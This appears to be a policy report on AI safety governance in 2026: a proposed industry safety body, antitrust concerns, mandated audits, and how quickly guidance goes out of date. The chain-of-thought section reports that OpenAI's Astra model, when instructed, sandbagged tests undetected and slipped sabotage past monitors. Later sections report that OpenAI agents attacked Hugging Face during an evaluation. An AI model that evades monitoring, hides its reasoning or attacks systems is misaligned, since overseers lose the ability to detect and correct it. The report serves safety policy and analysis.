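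| | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | All US commercial reactor operators | Compulsory by law for almost all firms that deal with the public | Undecided; three companies planning it |
| Inspection | Regular visits to every plant | Examinations of firms' records and conduct | Undecided whether it would test models itself |
| Penalties | Poor grade shown to other chief executives; higher insurance premium | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None described |
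| Government behind it | NRC, which can close a plant | SEC, which reviews rules and punishments | None |

According to these reports, SAFA would call itself a self-regulatory organisation, as FINRA does, but without the law that gives FINRA its power. A developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models. SAFA could still copy much of INPO without waiting for Congress. The three companies could sign contracts that give its inspectors regular access, and their chief executives could agree to meet once a year and see one another's grades. They would still lack an insurer that charges more for a bad grade and an agency that can step in when a company ignores a bad grade.

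Possible leaders of SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI policy under President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran its science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation while advising the Commerce Department's centre. Most people who know enough to lead such a body have ties to the companies or the government, so SAFA would need rules about who may help judge which company's models.

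As far as public reporting shows, the launch was still only planned in early December 2026. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and officials sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. The doubt is reasonable, since all three companies already belong to the Forum. SAFA would be justified only if it did something the Forum cannot, such as refusing to certify a model.

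### Antitrust law and the fear of a cartel

Competition law complicates any agreement among AI developers. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break American antitrust law, whatever their motives. In September Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss certain safety issues, including slowing down together.

Andrew Ferguson objected within days. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He argued that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption want protection from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing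 of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

OpenAI did not join Anthropic's request. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety and had been doing so for several weeks. Antitrust experts pointed to the federal agencies' earlier statement that companies may share cybersecurity information. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in November whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

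Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different things. A warning about a new jailbreak helps every customer without restricting anyone's sales. A common test method is also usually lawful if each company decides for itself what to do with the results. An agreement not to train a larger model before March is much closer to a limit on output, and careful lawyers would want explicit permission for it. SAFA's reported functions fall mostly into the legally safer categories.

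Competitors also worry that if governments or large customers came to expect SAFA's certificate, its three founders would decide who could enter the market. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies writing them. Cohere signed the Paris declaration two months later. 李 reports a related fear that SAFA would shut open-source developers out of drafting standards that might later bind them.

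The companies also have a commercial interest in strict rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are genuine. But he added that cheaper rivals threaten OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a large lasting advantage. A costly test could hurt those rivals more than it hurts the companies that designed it.

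This fear has some basis. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices served on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman answered it in a way that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen showed the answer to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had made no money from the scheme.

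The case also shows that existing law can punish the abuse, though slowly. A body that certifies AI models could reduce the risk by publishing its tests, letting outsiders help write them, and letting rejected developers appeal to someone who does not work for a competitor. Government supervision would also help, because courts have often shielded self-regulatory bodies in finance from antitrust claims on the grounds that the SEC supervises them. Without such a supervisor, SAFA would take a greater legal risk each time it punished a company, and its lawyers might advise it not to punish anyone.

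Meta rejects the whole approach. Mark Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports. His position avoids the danger of a cartel, but it leaves nobody to check the company. BP was responsible for its own trailers at the Texas City refinery, where 15 workers in or near them died in the 2005 explosion.

### Audits required by law

Legislators have begun to require or organise checks by outside auditors. The scope of an audit matters as much as having one. Illinois legislators had passed the first of these laws, SB 315, by June 2026. Its audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

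An audit that checked only whether a company followed its own policy would have been useful at Texas City, where BP had not finished the analysis that its procedure required. It would have been much less useful for the open chimney, because the auditor would have had no reason to ask whether the policy was strict enough. Such an audit also gives an AI developer a reason to promise less, since a company that had dropped its pledge to pause would pass more easily than one that had left the pledge in its policy and broken it.

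The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would go further for the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the requirements increase with a developer's size. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, says large developers would have a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. It adds that very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development in three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

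It was unclear how far the assessor's opinion would bind a developer. An earlier draft did not require companies to follow it, but an aide to Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, told Transformer that the version her office planned to introduce would. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

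California has passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law does much if developers can choose not to use an auditor. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He also wants the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

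Auditors need independence from the companies that pay them. There are so few very large AI developers that an auditor might have only three clients and would lose a third of its income if one left. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues suggests a remedy. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

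An AI law could do the same by collecting fees from developers and letting an agency assign the assessors. Random assignment would be harder with only a few qualified assessors, and Amuse on X is right that a shortage could delay new companies as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, study the supply of assessors every year. Rotating assessors among developers every few years would be a simpler start.

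Penalties also have to matter to companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in within two hours. A delayed release costs far more, so the power to stop one would probably influence a developer more than any likely fine. In October Anthropic proposed a draft bill that would let the federal government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that on 30 November Amodei also asked for outside audits that could block deployment.

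The breaches of 2026 fell far below the threshold for the emergency power in Anthropic's bill, so the government could not have used that power after any of them. Aviation and nuclear regulators can act on a badly maintained system before it puts dozens of lives at imminent risk. A regulator with only the emergency power would have to wait for a much worse incident or rely on the routine evaluations that the bill also requires.

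### Australia's plan and the White House accord

Australia and the United States responded to the incidents of 2026 in almost opposite ways. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety and security standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and respond as the standards change.

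A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. In its early years of process safety regulation, OSHA lacked this combination of a duty and people who could tell whether a company had met it. But the Australian plan was still an outline. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not given a starting date, a definition of a frontier company or the size of the penalties.

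On the same day, the government released recommendations from its review of how an OpenAI agent had entered a health website. One was to consider limiting how officials could use reports of incidents and near misses against the companies that submit them. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but its announcement of the new standards did not mention this protection. The final law will have to specify whether the protection covers a company that reports a breach late, as OpenAI did.

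The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and give a board committee oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach that the president called "self-policing".

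CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, because by February anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

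The accord sets no common standard for auditors, and companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. No agency can punish a company for missing a deadline. A false public claim of compliance could still be expensive, because the FTC can sometimes act against a company that deceives customers about its practices, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that openly left the accord would face much less risk.

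Some companies outside the Forum signed the accord, including Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Meta, a Forum member that is not among SAFA's planners, also signed, although its chief executive and Nvidia's had opposed new AI regulation. Forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Australia's law would reach further because it would apply to any frontier developer that wants to operate there, including a Chinese one. Neither measure can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

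These measures also don't deal directly with small firms that build on someone else's model. The model's developer could do that through its contracts. It could refuse to let a customer's agent handle payments or medical records until the customer has shown that it limits what the agent can reach, and could suspend access if the customer removes the limits. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut a customer off within minutes, whereas a fertiliser wholesaler that stops deliveries to a careless dealer still leaves the dealer with the stock already in its shed.

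## Whether guidance can keep up with AI

Auditors and regulators can only enforce advice that still fits the technology. CCPS published the second and third editions of its basic book on finding hazards 16 years apart. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Advice tied to what today's models can do may therefore be out of date before it is published, but advice on how to review a change can last for decades.

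### How often CCPS revises a book

CCPS released its first publication, the manual *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, in 1985. It published the second edition in 1992 and the third in April 2008. Wiley still sells the third edition.

CCPS doesn't say how long a book takes from proposal to print. The research institute Battelle wrote the first edition, which came out within about nine months of AIChE's decision to create CCPS. Part-time volunteers now oversee each book, so two years seems a fair guess for a long one.

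Such long gaps are tolerable mainly because chemistry does not change. The sodium and solvent that destroyed T2's reactor in 2007 would still start to react violently at about 199°C today. The methods also last. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the main techniques in the book, a team goes through a plant's design section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. Those questions suit a plant of any age. The second edition of the international HAZOP standard came out in 2016, 15 years after the first. The consultancy Primatech compared the two and found that the industry's best current practice was already consistent with the changes, several of which were clarifications.

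Slow revision still leaves general guidance out of date. CCPS published its book on layer of protection analysis in 2001 but did not add the method to its general book on hazard evaluation until 2008. An engineer who relied only on the 1992 edition of the general book would have missed the method for seven years.

### How fast the models change

METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed on half its attempts. Task length is the time a person needs, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

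In the same publication, METR found that the horizon's doubling time depended on the period measured: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are close to the 131-day figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* months. Suppose that *d* is four, the trend holds, and the horizon starts at 320 minutes. Guidance that takes 24 months would appear after the horizon had grown 64-fold, when models could do tasks that take a person about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Guidance that takes six months would appear after the horizon had grown 2.8-fold, when models could do tasks that take a person about 15 hours.

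| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (fit since 2024) | about 300-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 4 months (later readings) | 64-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 131 days (fit since 2023) | 48-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 196 days (fit since 2019) | 13-fold | 1.9-fold |

Over two years, the answer ranges from 13-fold to about 300-fold, so authors who take that long to write guidance can hardly guess what kind of model their readers will have. Over six months, the range is narrow enough to plan for.

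METR has had increasing trouble measuring the trend. In May 2026 it added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

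The doubling time seems more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

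AI development could also speed up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Advice fails when it assumes that models cannot do something that a new model can do, so a 64-fold increase in task length does not make a document 64 times less valid. The Forum's advice to prompt two models in the same way when comparing them would be as sound after six doublings as before. Task length is also an imperfect measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's original tasks also came with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most real work. The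 calculation gives a rough idea of how many outdated assumptions a slow committee risks making, but it can't identify them.

AI may not speed up the writing of guidance as much as it speeds up coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A model could draft a report in minutes, but for now people would still have to devise the tests the report recommends.

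### What happened to one Forum brief

The Frontier Model Forum publishes much faster than CCPS. It lists 18 issue briefs published between October 2023 and July 2026, or about one every two months. It sometimes follows a brief with a fuller document instead of a new edition. In 2025, for example, it published a technical report on thresholds four months after a brief on the same subject.

Some AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have software read it, and may catch a model planning something harmful before it acts. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) warned that this opportunity might be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum drew on that research in its industry guidance, also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and dated 27 January, about six months later.

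The Forum recommended that developers publish tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and use the results when designing models. It said that, all else equal, developers should not train the reasoning to "look nice", since a model might then learn to hide its intentions. It also recommended that they prefer designs that cannot reason at length without writing the steps down. The Forum said monitoring should be one of several layers of protection.

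The early evidence was encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable". In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented models' inability to control what they wrote as reassuring.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, seven months after the brief. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade, and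 that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But OpenAI called the drop in monitorability "substantial" in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra's design was also controversial. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that part of the model is looped, which means it passes information through the same layers several times, so some of its reasoning never becomes text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

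OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that such design changes would not be the cause of any future difficulty in monitoring. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 paper, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out, so he knew the risk well. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the looping contributed to the decline.

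| Advice in January 2026 | Position in September 2026 | Did the advice survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tests of how well people can monitor the reasoning | OpenAI's tests revealed the decline | Yes |
| All else equal, do not train the reasoning to look nice | Astra wrote down fewer incriminating details; OpenAI's overview gives no cause | Yes, but outsiders can't check whether developers follow it |
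| All else equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning | OpenAI used a partly looped design | In doubt |
| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature | OpenAI called it a core research goal and released a less monitorable model | Only as a goal, since the Forum set no minimum |
| Use monitoring as one layer among several | OpenAI kept monitoring and called for ways to audit models beyond their written reasoning | Yes |

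The advice on design was the least useful because it applied only with "all else equal". Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. With savings that large, all else is not equal, so a developer can adopt the new design without contradicting the brief. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. The Forum would be a natural body to host that work. A standard could set the largest drop in a monitoring score that a developer may accept between one model and the next.

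The recommendation on testing needs more detail too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four measures, and its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

The Forum had also written that advanced models would probably still need written reasoning for long chains of thought "in the near future". That prediction now needs qualifying. The Forum's publications page listed no new edition a week after Astra's release, though it was too early to expect one. A dated note on the January text would be enough to warn readers.

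### What ages quickly and what lasts

Statements about what current models can or can't do go out of date fastest, as the brief shows, and references to specific tests go out of date almost as fast. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent, because recent models did so well that the scores no longer distinguished between them. If a guidance document had set those two tests as its standard, almost any new model would now pass.

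Numerical thresholds have a similar weakness. California's threshold of 10^26 operations will fail to cover a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computation. Forecasts can become outdated even faster. Early in 2026 a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made the month before already seemed much too conservative.

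A threshold can also move with the technology. In November the Forum issued version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak scores from 0 to 3 on each of four measures. One is how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, so the baseline rises as those tools improve. The Forum does not have to rewrite the scale every few months, but a jailbreak that scores 0 on this measure in 2028 might have scored 2 in 2026. The ratings can therefore hide "risk creep", as any moving baseline can, but developers can still use them to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

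Procedures last longest, because they tell people what to do when something changes without predicting what the change will be.

### Management of change

Under a procedure called management of change, nobody may alter a plant until a qualified person has reviewed the change and someone with authority has approved it in writing. The only exception is a replacement in kind, such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one. OSHA's process safety standard has required the procedure since 1992.

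Chemical engineers learned to value reviewing changes before making them after an accident at Flixborough, England, in 1974. Staff had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and joined the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Nobody with the right training checked the design. The pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. T2 Laboratories made a less visible change in 2005, when it enlarged its batches by a third without any recorded safety analysis. A reviewer would have asked whether the cooling system could still cope.

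CCPS's book on hazard evaluation has a section on these reviews, a worked example from a plant that makes vinyl chloride, and a blank form. CCPS also points out that a hazard evaluation of an existing plant may reveal gaps in how the plant manages changes.

The procedure would transfer to AI with few alterations.

| Question | Chemical plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change? | A new chemical, batch size, piece of equipment or operating procedure | Further training, a new tool, a different safety classifier, permission to run for longer |
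| What is exempt? | A part with the same specification | Moving the same model to identical servers |
| What does the reviewer check? | Whether the cooling, relief valves and instructions still suit the process | Which safety tests relied on the old version or its settings, and which to repeat |
| When does approval have to come? | Before start-up | Before anyone uses the changed model, including the developer's own staff |
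| What happens to temporary changes? | They expire on a set date | An agent loses its internet access when the test ends |

OpenAI adopted something close to this after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its staff cannot use a new Astra model until the model passes a behavioural evaluation. Use is then restricted for a period before the model becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new safeguards. These claims come from OpenAI itself, but an outside auditor could easily check them by asking for each model's dated approval.

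Changes to an AI model are harder to review than changes to a plant. An engineer can usually trace which parts of a plant a new pipe affects, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, so the reviewer has to repeat tests that seem unrelated to the change. METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that updates a model every week could not wait that long each time. It would have to run a few hours of automatic tests for a minor update and reserve full evaluations for a new model or a powerful new tool.

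People would disagree about which changes are minor and which are major. For example, on 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Management of change should treat dots as a major change, because an always-on agent has far more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. But a developer might call dots a new product and not a changed model.

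The procedure keeps up with AI because every change triggers a review. If developers release models twice as often, they do twice as many reviews, and nobody has to rewrite the guidance. However, the reviewers may struggle with the extra work, and when hurried they can end up signing the form without properly checking the change.

### Learning without decades of accidents

Management of change became standard practice partly because 28 people died at Flixborough, and much of process safety also came from accidents. Bhopal led to CCPS, Texas City to shared accident statistics, and T2 to a new requirement for engineering degrees. The rest of the industry survived each accident and learned from it. An AI industry that learned the same way would need accidents too, and some AI researchers fear that one could be too large to recover from.

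Even a survivable AI accident might yield fewer lessons than a chemical accident does. The CSB published its final report on the Texas City explosion two years after it happened. If AI models' time horizon kept doubling every four months, a report that took as long would describe models with one sixty-fourth the time horizon of those available when it was published.

Developers can reduce that delay with short documents that they update continually. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a dated change log, which recorded six changes in the first four weeks. One of them corrected scores from a test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. Such frequent changes make it harder for regulators to know which version applied on a given day, but a developer can solve this by recording the version it followed for each model. But faster updates do not help with a disaster that nobody has seen before.

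Near misses can help with that, because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The chemical industry's experience suggests that people have to act on them. T2 carried on after three of its first ten batches overheated. AI developers also have unusually good evidence in their models' written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will learn less from each near miss.

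Near misses with today's models may also be a poor guide to much more capable ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* expressed the hope that legible reasoning would let developers practise safety techniques "at an easier difficulty". That is worth doing, but Astra shows that a technique that works on one model can work less well on its successor.

Testing models before release is a direct way to look for danger. Under Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days, so the test results would still be reasonably current when the model came out. An executive order in June had already directed officials to design a system to give the government access for up to 30 days.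 De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the idea in principle but objects to the White House's plan to keep the system secret. Secrecy would also stop other developers from learning how to test their own models.

Tests cannot fully replace experience. T2's laboratory batches never revealed the reaction that later destroyed the plant. Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when told to, so a low score may not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Tests can also cause accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Testing that begins shortly before release may therefore begin too late, and developers need secure test environments during training.

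Slower development would give every other remedy more time. If the time horizon doubled once a year instead of every four months, it would grow fourfold during the 24 months some guidance takes to produce, as it now does in eight months. The delays and pauses that some companies announced in 2026 help slightly, but one company's delay does little to slow the field. The Forum would also have to keep producing guidance in about six months, because a committee that expects more time may take longer.
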